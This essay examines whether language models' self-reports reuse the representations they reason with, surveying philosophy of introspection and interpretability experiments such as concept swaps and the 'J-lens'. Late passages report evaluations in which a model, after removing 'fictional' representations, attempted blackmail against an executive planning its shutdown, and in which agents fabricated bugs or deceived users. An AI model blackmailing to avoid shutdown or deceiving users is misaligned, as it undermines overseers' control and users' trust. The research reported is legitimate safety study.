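The entitlement to self-ascriptions that Burge described in 1996 comes from critical reasoning, so a creature that cannot treat its reasons as reasons would not have it. By contrast, one motive for believing in entitlements at all, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement*, is to allow that children and animals can have warranted beliefs about the world even though they do not reflect on what warrants them. If cogito-like judgments get their warrant from understanding rather than from critical reasoning, the thinker has to understand the judgment, though not the philosophical explanation of why it is true. A mechanism whose self-ascriptions were never false could therefore satisfy a reliabilist, provided that they were beliefs, but it would satisfy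 Burge only if whatever made them also understood them.

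## What would it mean for a language model's self-report to reuse the state it reports?

Anyone can get a language model to print a true sentence about itself. Prompted with "I am representing that", it might continue with "water is wet". Each word it prints becomes part of its input, so its layers process "water", "is" and "wet". If processing those words amounts to representing that water is wet, the model makes its sentence true by printing it, much as Oscar makes his judgment true by judging.

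Burge was writing about people, so this extends his argument beyond what he proposed. Philosophers who discuss introspection in language models have started from other arguments. In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that models may be better at introspection than people are. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that current models do not introspect at all, drawing on work by Sydney Shoemaker and Gareth Evans about why people do not mistake others' mental states for their own.

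The model's sentence only comes close to verifying itself. A model that repeats a sentence from its prompt may copy the words one by one without ever combining them into the thought that water is wet. Oscar judges in a single act, but a model may print "I am representing that" before its activations favour "water" over "snow". It is also unclear whether a model that prints a sentence has judged anything, and a self-verifying judgment requires more than true words, as the example of the tourist in Berlin showed.

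Even if the sentence verified itself, it would rarely answer the question people ask. Suppose a model has said that the animal that spins webs has eight legs, and someone asks which animal it was representing when it worked that out. It replies, "a spider". Printing the reply ensures that the model represents a spider now, but not that it did so a moment ago, since it might have produced "eight" from a stock phrase about webs and legs. "I am representing an ant" would have been just as certain to be true if the model had printed that instead. The questioner wants a reply that would have differed if the earlier state had differed, and a sentence that comes out true whatever that state was cannot provide one.

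Boghossian made a similar complaint about "I was just thinking that *p*". The complaint matters more for models, because almost every question about a model's internal states concerns something that was there before the reply. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, excludes the trivial case by definition, requiring that the state exist independently of the report and that reporting it neither constitute nor change it. Some models divide their work among many sub-networks called "experts", and Geiping trains models to report facts such as which expert ranked highest for a given word. One of the models has 256 experts in each layer, so a random guess would be right once in 256 tries on average. Such a report can be false, and anyone with access to the model's computations can check it.

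### Three ways to produce the same report

Suppose the model represented a spider before it answered "eight", and later prints "I was representing a spider". The word "spider" in the report could have come from at least three places.

```
REUSE
  spider --> "eight"
  spider --> "I was representing a spider"

READOUT
  spider --> "eight"
  spider --> a record that spider was active
         --> "I was representing a spider"

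SEPARATE DESCRIPTION
  spider --> "eight"
  training text, or the wording of the question
         --> "I was representing a spider"
```

In **reuse**, the representation that the model used to count legs also supplies the word "spider" in its report. In **readout**, that representation causes a new one, which the model uses to produce its report. In **separate description**, the report does not depend on the earlier representation. The model might print "spider" because anyone who read the question would say the same.

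In terms of the whiteboard with the meeting time on it, reuse is roughly like writing "Anna says that" in front of the sentence already on the board, and readout is like copying the sentence onto a slip of paper. Separate description is like asking a colleague who hasn't seen the board but knows that meetings are usually at noon. The colleague may well be right, so we can't tell how a model produced a report just from the fact that the report is correct.

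When a language model produces a word, components called **attention heads** copy information from earlier positions to the current one and transform it on the way, so the model does not work directly on the earlier activations. If every copy counted as readout, a language model could hardly reuse anything. A more useful test counts the report as readout if it relies on an additional representation that the model does not need for counting legs and that could stand for a different animal. The model is reusing the spider representation if the report draws on it in the same way as any other task would.

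### What should happen when experimenters intervene

These mechanisms lead to different predictions. An experimenter could replace the spider representation with an ant representation, using the method that changes the leg count from eight to six. The experimenter could also try to change the animal in the report without affecting the leg count, or could block the path from the spider representation to the report.

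| Intervention | Reuse | Readout | Separate description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange spider for ant | Answer "six", report "ant" | Answer "six", report "ant", if the exchange comes before the readout forms | Answer "six", report "spider" |
| Alter only the report | Impossible, short of overwriting the final words | Answer "eight", report "ant" | Answer "eight", report "ant" |
| Block the path from spider to the report | Answer "eight", report loses "spider" | Answer "eight", report loses "spider" | No change |

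Exchanging and blocking distinguish a separate description from the other mechanisms, because only a separate description leaves the report unchanged. They do little to distinguish reuse from readout. To do that, the experimenter has to alter the report alone. If this works, and the report depends on the spider representation, the model has a readout and can misidentify its state by representing a spider and reporting an ant. With reuse, the report has no content of its own to alter, just as Oscar has no second source for the content of his self-ascription.

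An experimenter can always force a model to print "ant" by interfering after the last layer, but the change has to come earlier, while the model is still working out what to report. Reuse is harder to establish than readout. To show readout, an experimenter only has to find one place where intervening changes the report but not the answer. Failing to find such a place doesn't establish reuse, because the experimenter may not have looked hard enough.

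Exchanging representations can also mislead. A model may hold "spider" in several layers at once, so an exchange in one layer could leave the report unchanged even though the model reuses what it represents. The opposite error can arise when an intervention changes both a state and the report, but the change in the report does not pass through the state. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. For example, adding a vector for "ant" may only make the model more likely to print "ant" wherever an animal's name would fit. Further training has the same problem, because training a model to take risks might separately teach it to describe itself as a risk-taker. Morris and Plunkett therefore put little weight on a model's success in naming a concept that experimenters have added. Blocking every path from the altered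 state to the report would help detect bypassing. If the report still changes to "ant", the intervention has bypassed that state.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, carried out interventions of this kind. They gave models a prompt with ten labelled words, added a concept vector to the activations at one word or at none, and asked which word they had changed. Guessing among the ten would be right 10 per cent of the time. On trials with an added vector, the average score was 54 per cent for a Qwen model, 44 for a Llama model and 66 for a Gemma model. Random vectors of the same size did not produce this result, so the models were not just responding to the size of the added vector.

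In each model, the researchers then found a group of 32 "gate" attention heads in the middle layers that influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer that influenced which word it picked. When they reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an added vector, the models answered "none" more often, although the vector was still there. When they made the router heads attend to the wrong word, that word became the most common answer in all three models, though less reliably in Gemma.

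The second result is consistent with a readout, because the models now reported the vector in a different place even though it had not moved. However, they were reporting the location of a disturbance, which they had no other use for. A report of a concept that the model is already using to answer a question might work differently.

### Wrapping a concept in "I am thinking about"

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests, without relying on self-reports, whether models can strategically use what they know about their own states, for example by passing on a question they would probably get wrong. Ackerman has also proposed that an introspective state consists of a subject, "I", that wraps a concept in an attitude. The concept may be a single idea such as "bread", a proposition such as "the dish is in the cupboard", or something already wrapped, such as "I know where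 the dish is".

Ackerman asks only for a close connection between the wrapped state and the original one, so the wrapped state need not contain the original, even though the word "wrapping" suggests it. The bread state may be part of "I am thinking about bread", may cause it, or may be caused by it. The first is reuse and the second is readout. The third resembles the trivial case, in which the report creates the state it describes. So the proposal describes how a self-ascription is put together but doesn't settle which mechanism produces it. It does rule out one kind of separate description, a ready-made sentence about itself that the model retrieves, because the model has to build the wrapped state on the spot.

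Reporting the attitude raises the same difficulty as Oscar's case at the frozen lake. "I am representing that *p*" requires only an active representation of *p*, like "thinking" in Burge's weak sense. "I am certain that *p*" requires more, so a model could reuse its spider representation in the sentence "I was certain that it was a spider" and be right that it represented a spider but wrong that it was certain.

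A further problem is what the "I" in a self-report refers to. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) argues that a self-report is evidence for the state it describes only if its "I" refers to the machine that produces it and the report is causally connected to that state. Šekrst studied small models whose developers had published the intermediate stages of their training. One of them, a version of OLMo 2 trained to follow instructions, typically described a human day when asked for its own diary. When Šekrst asked it to write as a fictional AI, 12 of its 25 entries had recognisably AI-like content.

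The largest of these models had 1.4 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to the far larger models people now use. But a model of any size could reuse one of its own states in a report that isn't about itself. For example, a model writing a diary for an invented character might print "I was thinking about toast" by using its own representation of toast, but "I" would refer to the character. Oscar doesn't face this difficulty, because nobody else could be making his judgment.

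### The temperature dispute

Researchers disagree about which of these reports to call introspection, and much of the argument began with a setting called **temperature**. After a model scores every possible next token, the temperature determines how randomly the software picks one. At a low temperature it nearly always picks a token with a very high score, and it picks unlikely tokens more often as the temperature rises.

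In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They applied this definition to Google's Gemini models. One model wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. Comșa and Shanahan did not count this description as introspection, because it most likely came from the many descriptions human writers have given of their own work.

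They did accept some reports of temperature. A model can write a sentence about elephants, consider how unusual it is, and conclude that its temperature is probably high or low. The temperature causally affects the report through the sentence, which the model has already written and anyone else can read.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, objected with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the reading. If he then correctly says that he has a fever, a causal process links his state to his report, but he has not introspected. The paper's definition of introspection requires **privileged access**, which means that the process must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The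 process does not have to be infallible.

The researchers ran two studies in June 2025 on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first tested whether the models were responding to temperature or only to the style of their own sentences. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). The prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence. The model then had to reflect on its temperature and finish with "HIGH" or "LOW". The researchers ran each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 trials per model.

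The answers depended on the prompt. Whatever the real setting, all four models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one. The creature mattered less, although three of the models answered "HIGH" more often for unicorns and murlocs than for elephants.

For the second study, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, where the difference should be easiest to detect. They showed each sentence to all four models, along with the kind of sentence and the creature that the prompt had asked for, and had them judge the writer's temperature. They then compared each model's judgment of its own temperature, made immediately after writing, with judgments by other models and by the same model shown the sentence afresh. None of these judgments was more accurate than chance, and the writers did no better than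 the other models. Models that relied on the prompt would be expected to score at chance, since the researchers had asked for crazy sentences equally often at high and low temperatures.

The studies are convincing about temperature. They also count against the lightweight definition by its own standard, because a report that is right no more often than a coin toss is not reliably accurate. But temperature is a poor test of reuse, because the sampling software applies it after the model has computed its scores. Unless the prompt gives the setting, the model has no representation of it to reuse or read out, and could only infer it from its output, as an outsider would. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether a model could report "spider" from the representation it had used to count legs.

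Zakharova makes a related criticism. Someone who writes a paragraph about elephants might later judge from its muddled style that they had been anxious, but they could judge a stranger's paragraph in the same way. A report made this way could be wrong about *whose* state it describes. Philosophers also call this misidentification, but it is a different mistake from Oscar's supposed one, since he was never at risk of confusing his thought with somebody else's.

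Requiring privileged access also rules out the trivial case. When a model prints "I am representing that water is wet", any reader can tell that the model has just processed those words. The web-spinning question fails as a test for the same reason, since an outsider can work out from the question that the answer involves a spider. To show privileged access, an experimenter must ask about a state that the text does not reveal.

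### Does introspection need a second representation?

Lindsey requires more than a causal link between the state and the report. The report has to be accurate, and it has to be grounded, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer doesn't meet the grounding condition if it merely learned the phrase in training. The influence must also be internal, which rules out cases where a model judges its sampling temperature from its own sentences. Finally, the report has to come from a metacognitive representation, one that represents the state as the model's own.

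Lindsey explains the last requirement with an imaginary case. Experimenters ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it towards the word "love". It replies, "I am thinking about love." This reply need not show any awareness, because the model may have begun with "I am thinking about" since people answer such questions that way, and then added the word that the stimulation favoured. Lindsey calls this a "direct translation" of the state into language.

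Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ask for privileged access and for evidence of a second-order process that researchers can separate from the model's first-order processing. They point out that everything a language model does depends on its activations, and nobody thinks a model introspects when it uses them to decide whether a film review is positive. Detecting interference would not be enough either. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large, and it would often be right without representing anything about them. Singh and colleagues compare the second-order process to reflection in programming. Like any program, a reflective program uses the values in its memory, but it can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

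The table applies each standard to the cases so far. The last column covers reports like the temperature judgments, supposing for comparison that they were accurate.

| Standard | Report that creates its own state | Reuse | Readout | Inference from printed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal link | Arguably passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Privileged access | Fails | Passes if outsiders would need a costlier method | Passes if outsiders would need a costlier method | Fails |
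| Metacognitive representation | Fails | Passes only if the model also represents the state as its own | Passes if the new representation is about the state | Fails |
| Separable second-order process | Fails | Hard to show | Passes if the new representation is about the state | Fails |

The demand for a separable process fits badly with Burge's account, in which Oscar thinks his thought by ascribing it to himself and needs no inner observer. Suppose an experimenter found the equivalent in a model, so that every change to the spider representation changed both the number of legs and the report, and no intervention could change the animal in one without changing it in the other. This would be excellent evidence for reuse, but the experimenter would have failed to find a separate process that tracks which animal the model is representing.

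Other researchers count this kind of overlap in a report's favour. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) treat an immediate cause shared by a model's behaviour and its report as evidence of grounding. Geiping does not require any particular pathway, arguing that telling a second-order circuit from a parallel one would be as tenuous as the original question about introspection. Even Singh and colleagues allow that separability is only a practical sign of second-order representation, not part of what it is.

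The conflict with Lindsey's standard is milder. Burge's thinker not only has a thought but also ascribes it to himself, which requires the concepts of thinking and of himself. In the "love" case, the model would have printed the self-ascribing part, "I am thinking about," whatever its state, and the stimulation only filled in the blank. A representation of *a thought about love* could contain the model's representation of love and still be metacognitive, if something in the model represents love as what the model is thinking about, rather than as a word in the prompt or as what someone else is thinking about.

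Experimenters could test for a second-order process and for its reuse of first-order content together. They could first try to remove whatever leads the model to ascribe the spider representation to itself. If the model still answered "eight" but could no longer report that it had been representing a spider, they would have separated the self-ascription from the leg-counting. They could then restore what they had removed and replace the spider representation with an ant representation. If the answer and the report changed together, and experimenters still found no way to change the animal in the report alone, the model would seem to have a second-order process that reuses the first-order content. Lindsey's own experiments offer only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

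Someone who only wants to know which animal the model was representing may not need that process. The direct translation that Lindsey excludes could be more trustworthy than a readout for this purpose, because it involves no second representation of the animal that could be wrong.

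## Do language models report from the same representations they reason with?

The most extensive evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers looked for representations that a model is disposed to put into words, then tested whether the model also reasons with them. They ran most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models.

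The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes side by side, and that a person becomes conscious of something when information about it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can draw on. Psychologists usually test whether people were conscious of something by asking them what they noticed. Gurnee and colleagues claim that some of Claude's representations are available both for report and for flexible reasoning, while most are not. They take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

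### How the Jacobian lens works

An activation has no label showing that it is about spiders, so the researchers built the **Jacobian lens**, or J-lens, in three steps to find out which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce.

1. They ran the model on a passage and calculated how a tiny change to the activation at one layer and position would change the final-layer activations, at that position and at every later one. Mathematicians call the matrix that records these rates of change a Jacobian.
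2. They averaged these matrices over the positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text.
3. They multiplied the average by *W*, the model's fixed matrix for scoring tokens.

In symbols, where h(l, t) is the activation at layer l and position t:

```
J(l)    = average of  ∂h(final, t') / ∂h(l, t)
          over passages and over positions t' ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(l) · h ) )
```

The *norm* step rescales the vector, as the model does before its own last step, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. This gives a ranked list of words for any activation. Each token's row of *W* · *J*(*l*) is its direction at layer *l*. These directions are the **J-lens vectors**, and experimenters can add, remove or exchange them like other concept vectors.

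Averaging over many passages helps separate what a representation means from what the model is using it for in a particular passage. When the question is how many legs the animal that spins webs has, strengthening the spider representation makes "eight" more likely. Across a thousand unrelated passages, the same change should mostly make "spider" more likely.

An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out the Jacobian and applies *W* directly to the activation. It works fairly well in late layers but often produces meaningless fragments in earlier ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that the older tools mainly estimate which token the model will predict next, while the J-lens estimates how a representation influences the output.

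A model's vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has numbers, so combining enough J-lens vectors can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the **J-space** as the set of activations that combine only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is what is left over. The J-space part accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations (how much they differ from one another). Its content is recognisable only from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end, where the lens starts to show the word the model is about to output.

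The lens can show only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The list also has no structure, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can all appear on it without amounting to the thought that spiders have eight legs.

### Exchanging the concept a model reports

In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was prominent on the lens's list, and the model said "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for soccer and rugby, it said "Rugby".

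That result is almost guaranteed, because the lens picks out directions that make the model say particular words. A more informative version used concept vectors the researchers obtained without the lens. To get each vector, they recorded the activation just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7 per cent of the variance.

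The researchers scaled the two parts to the same size, repeated the exchange with each, and checked whether the new item reached the model's five most likely answers. It did so on 59 per cent of trials with the J-space part and 5 per cent with the remainder, compared with 88 per cent with the J-lens vectors themselves. Even the remainder's small effect passed through the J-space. Later layers could have detected rugby in the remainder and written it back into the J-space, and the effect disappeared when the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-space values at their original levels.

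A model can also report a concept it was not about to mention. The researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. As it read this message, they added the J-lens vector for a concept such as lightning. Claude named the concept in most trials, and only at the point in its reply where it said what it had detected.

These reports depended on a small group of attention heads, about 1 per cent of those in the relevant layers, that copy J-space content from one position to another. When the researchers switched off this group, the model's rate of reporting the concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it. So the model did not produce these reports independently of the J-space content.

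### Exchanging the concept a model reasons with

The lens's design doesn't ensure that a model uses the same direction to say "spider" and to work out how many legs a spider has. The researchers tested this with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" appeared on the lens's list. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's most likely answer changed from 8 to 6.

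The exchange also worked on plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens's list included "fight" before the model began the next line, which it ended with "the coming fight". Exchanging "fight" for "light" made the model write "morning light" instead, changing the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, exchanging that step made the matching new answer rank first in 70 per cent of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The exchange may work because the ant vector already contains a bit of "six", so that the model never looks up how many legs an ant has. The researchers tested this by exchanging the answers directly. If the ant vector worked only by bringing "six" with it, both exchanges should have taken effect in the same layers, but exchanging the middle step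 took effect about 17 per cent earlier.

They then repeated the comparison between the J-space part and the remainder on 90 such questions, this time building each concept vector by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same middle step through different clues. The J-space part carried roughly 10–15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 per cent of questions, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28 per cent of questions, but only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space. This suggests that most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space.

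The model could also use a single vector to answer several questions. When the researchers swapped the France vector for the China vector, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that had been only weakly present in the lens before the swap, and swaps between number words were the least successful. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for number words poorly match how it represents them.

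### Saying "French" while writing Spanish

The experiments so far show that reports and reasoning both depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for tasks that don't depend on it. They gave the model eight short passages, each in a language that the text never named, and several tasks for each passage. They then swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language. The results below are for a Spanish passage with French as the replacement.

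| Task | Normal response | Response after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches language | Yes | Yes |

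The lens listed the name of the language about equally often in every task, but only some tasks used it. Across the eight passages, the language the model named and its inferences from that language changed on essentially every trial, while its continuations and its detection of the inserted sentence hardly changed.

A second experiment used the number of characters in a line of text, which models track in order to place line breaks. When the model was only continuing a passage, no numbers appeared on the lens's list. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". After they swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, the model answered "65". When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The same swap did not move the model's line breaks. The results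 were similar across 11 passages.

These experiments support the view that, in deliberate reasoning, the model's reports reuse the representations it reasons with. The representation that determines which language the model names also determines which author and which currency it names. If the report had relied on a separate description, the exchange should have changed the inferences but not the report.

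For automatic processing, the evidence points to readout. The model must have some record of line length when it breaks lines, but that record is not in the J-space. When someone asks for the number, the model produces a second representation of it there, and the experiment caused this second representation not to match the first. Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-space as re-encoding content in a verbal format. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, compare this split with human vision, where some illusions distort what people say they see without necessarily distorting how they reach for it.

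The language experiment has a weakness, however, because the researchers made the exchange only at the question's tokens, not the passage's. A model continuing the passage can still draw on dozens of unaltered Spanish words, so its fluent Spanish does not show that continuation never uses the J-space. The same words were available when the model was asked to name the language, yet it still answered "French", so the two tasks at least rely on different sources. Exchanging the languages throughout the passage would be a stricter test.

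In the line-length experiment, the researchers did make the exchange at every position. But no numbers were on the lens's list during continuation, so there was little to exchange. The stable line breaks are consistent with a separate record of length, but also with a record that the lens misses because it doesn't line up with the tokens for numbers.

In another experiment, suggested by Dehaene and Naccache, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model could deliberately avoid a word. They gave it a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the France vector from the early J-space layers barely affected naming, but made the model fail to avoid "France" about five times as often. Removing it from the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. So at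 least one deliberate use of the concept depends on early-layer vectors that have little effect on reporting it. The model represents France with a series of vectors at different layers, and reporting and reasoning may share only some of them.

### Representing a concept as one's own thought

Most of these questions are about the world. A model could answer "Which language is this passage in?", for example, without representing anything about itself. As with Evans's question about a third world war, the answer may reveal what the model represents, but it doesn't ascribe a representation to the model.

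A few results come closer to self-ascription. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens's list included "orange", along with words such as "thinking" and "imagine", which appeared in earlier layers. When they told it *not* to think about something, the forbidden concept nearly always appeared, and so did signs of failure; words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93 per cent of these trials and "damn" on 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent for the same model before its training as an assistant. The researchers tentatively interpret these words as a trace of the model monitoring its own thinking, but note that the instruction itself might have prompted them, whether or not the model had failed.

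Dehaene and Naccache distinguish whether information is available throughout a system from whether the system can monitor itself. They find clear evidence of availability in Claude but only preliminary evidence of self-monitoring, and recommend testing whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge. A model with availability but no self-monitoring could reuse its representation of a spider to produce a report without having the metacognitive representation that Lindsey requires.

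The J-space also affects how models talk about experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Claude normally uses the language of sensation and feeling. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position in some of the middle layers, Claude wrote just as fluently but in a detached, mechanical style. The same change occurred when Claude described a person who had just opened a letter from a long-lost acquaintance, so the result does not show that the original narration described anything in the model.

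### How much does the lens guarantee in advance?

The J-lens is built to select for reportability, so it was almost certain to find directions that affect what a model says. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) confirms this on 19 open models. In 18 of them, adding a word's J-lens vector halfway through the layers made that word the most likely output for 92–100 per cent of the words tested. This is good evidence that the vectors affect output as their definition implies, but it doesn't show whether models reason with them.

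Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens vectors influence an unusually wide range of later computations, and they treat this as a sign of a shared workspace. In their part of the commentary, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and the researchers Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long question this inference. They point out that we should expect a tool designed to find directions with large effects on the output to find directions with large internal effects, even if each direction produces those effects in a different way.

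Later mathematical work makes the worry more specific. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the lens's signal comes mainly from tokens close to the activation and from a few specific positions elsewhere. Pushing along a direction that later layers amplify should have more effect on almost anything the model does. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, the next layer's processing strengthened J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions.

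Scaling the J-space part and the remainder of a concept to the same size may therefore still have favoured the J-space part. The gap between 59 and 5 per cent could partly reflect how strongly the model amplifies each. The blocking experiments are harder to explain this way. If the remainder had its own weaker route to the answer, holding the J-space fixed should have left most of the remainder's effect intact, but that effect fell from 28 per cent to 6.

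Broader damage to the J-space also impaired some tasks much more than others. Removing its ten strongest vectors at each position over a wide range of layers brought accuracy on the two-step questions close to zero, but the model could judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions and extract answers from a passage about as well as before. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it no longer had to hold intermediate results in the J-space. Removing an arbitrary set of powerful directions would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

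### Training a model on what it would say if asked

If models reason with the representations they report from, then changing what a model would say about a situation should change how it behaves there, even if nobody asks it about the situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers collected partly finished tasks from Haiku 4.5, some of which involved misconduct. At a random point in each task, they inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a thoughtful answer with the help of ethical principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They then removed the principles and trained the model to produce these answers, without training it on how to carry out the tasks.

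In the first evaluation, the researchers placed the model in the middle of a task in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. They asked for a progress report without inviting the model to reflect. The second evaluation gave the model a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Another language model scored the replies from 0 for honest disclosure to 1 for outright deception. The researchers then removed the J-lens vectors for ethical words that had become more active after training, such as "honestly" and "truth", and scored the model again.

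| Evaluation | Model | Normal score | Score with ethical words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Invented bug | Trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Deceptive role | Trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Training the model on answers to a question that nobody asked made it more honest. On the invented bugs, removing the ethical words undid nearly all the improvement but had no effect on the original model, which is strong evidence that the training worked through those representations. The result for deceptive roles is less clear, because removing the words also made the original model more deceptive, by 0.10. The increase of 0.18 in the trained model may therefore partly reflect a general effect.

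Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the paper at Anthropic's invitation in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. He liked the training experiment but thought it added little support for the main claims, because other theories of how language models work could have motivated it too. Many theories allow that training a model to talk about honesty might make it more honest. This objection is fair regarding the improvement in behaviour, but it does less to explain why removing particular J-lens vectors reversed that improvement.

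Nanda was also sceptical of an experiment on blackmail. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Without intervention, the model wrote that it was in a test in 71 per cent of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share fell to 3 per cent and the model attempted blackmail 13 times. This could mean that the same representations affect both what the model says about its situation and what it does. Nanda's simpler explanation is that the intervention stopped the model from writing certain words in its reasoning, and the absence of those words changed its behaviour.

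### Replications and later tests

Nanda accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps, and that the J-lens gives imperfect access to it. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on the model's reports. Experiments on working between languages also replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not. Nanda thinks the failures may be due to experimenter error or to Qwen being a weaker model.

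The result on two-step questions matters most for reuse. Exchanging the middle step seemed to work weakly on Qwen, but exchanging the answer was consistently more effective. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. A model might find the capital of the country that makes champagne by combining a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city, without first identifying France. In that case, exchanging France for another country would work only because it also shifted the model towards another capital. Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for Claude, where exchanging the middle step took effect earlier. But because it may apply to Qwen, his replication supports shared representations more clearly for reports than for reasoning.

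Other attempts test less. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, found that the older logit lens predicted upcoming tokens better than the J-lens in two small models from 2019. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens is poor at predicting the next token in Claude, which they attribute to its looking for intermediate concepts. The GPT-2 experiment also looked at tokens further ahead, where the J-lens should have done better but did not. The experiment did not test reasoning or self-reports, and models that small may not have much of a J-space.

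In a forum comment, Viswanath describes adding one concept inside the J-space and another outside it. The model named only the concept inside. But its ability to report a concept changed gradually as he varied how much of the activation he counted as J-space. If this holds up, being in the J-space is a matter of degree, and some representations may be only partly available for report.

Butlin and colleagues accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can both report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that govern what enters it and what it affects. They are also unsure that Claude has a workspace in the theory's full sense, which would require specialised modules for it to connect. Reuse requires only the privileged set, since a spider representation could supply both the leg count and the report even if representations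 of musical notes reached the output through different mechanisms.

In a more serious challenge, *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) argues that ordinary exchanges can't show which part of a network does the computing. Suppose one part represents who is holding each object, another represents where each person is, and someone asks the network where the football is. The first part may send the holder's name, which the second uses to look up the place, or it may send the place itself, which the second merely passes on. Replacing the message changes the answer in both cases.

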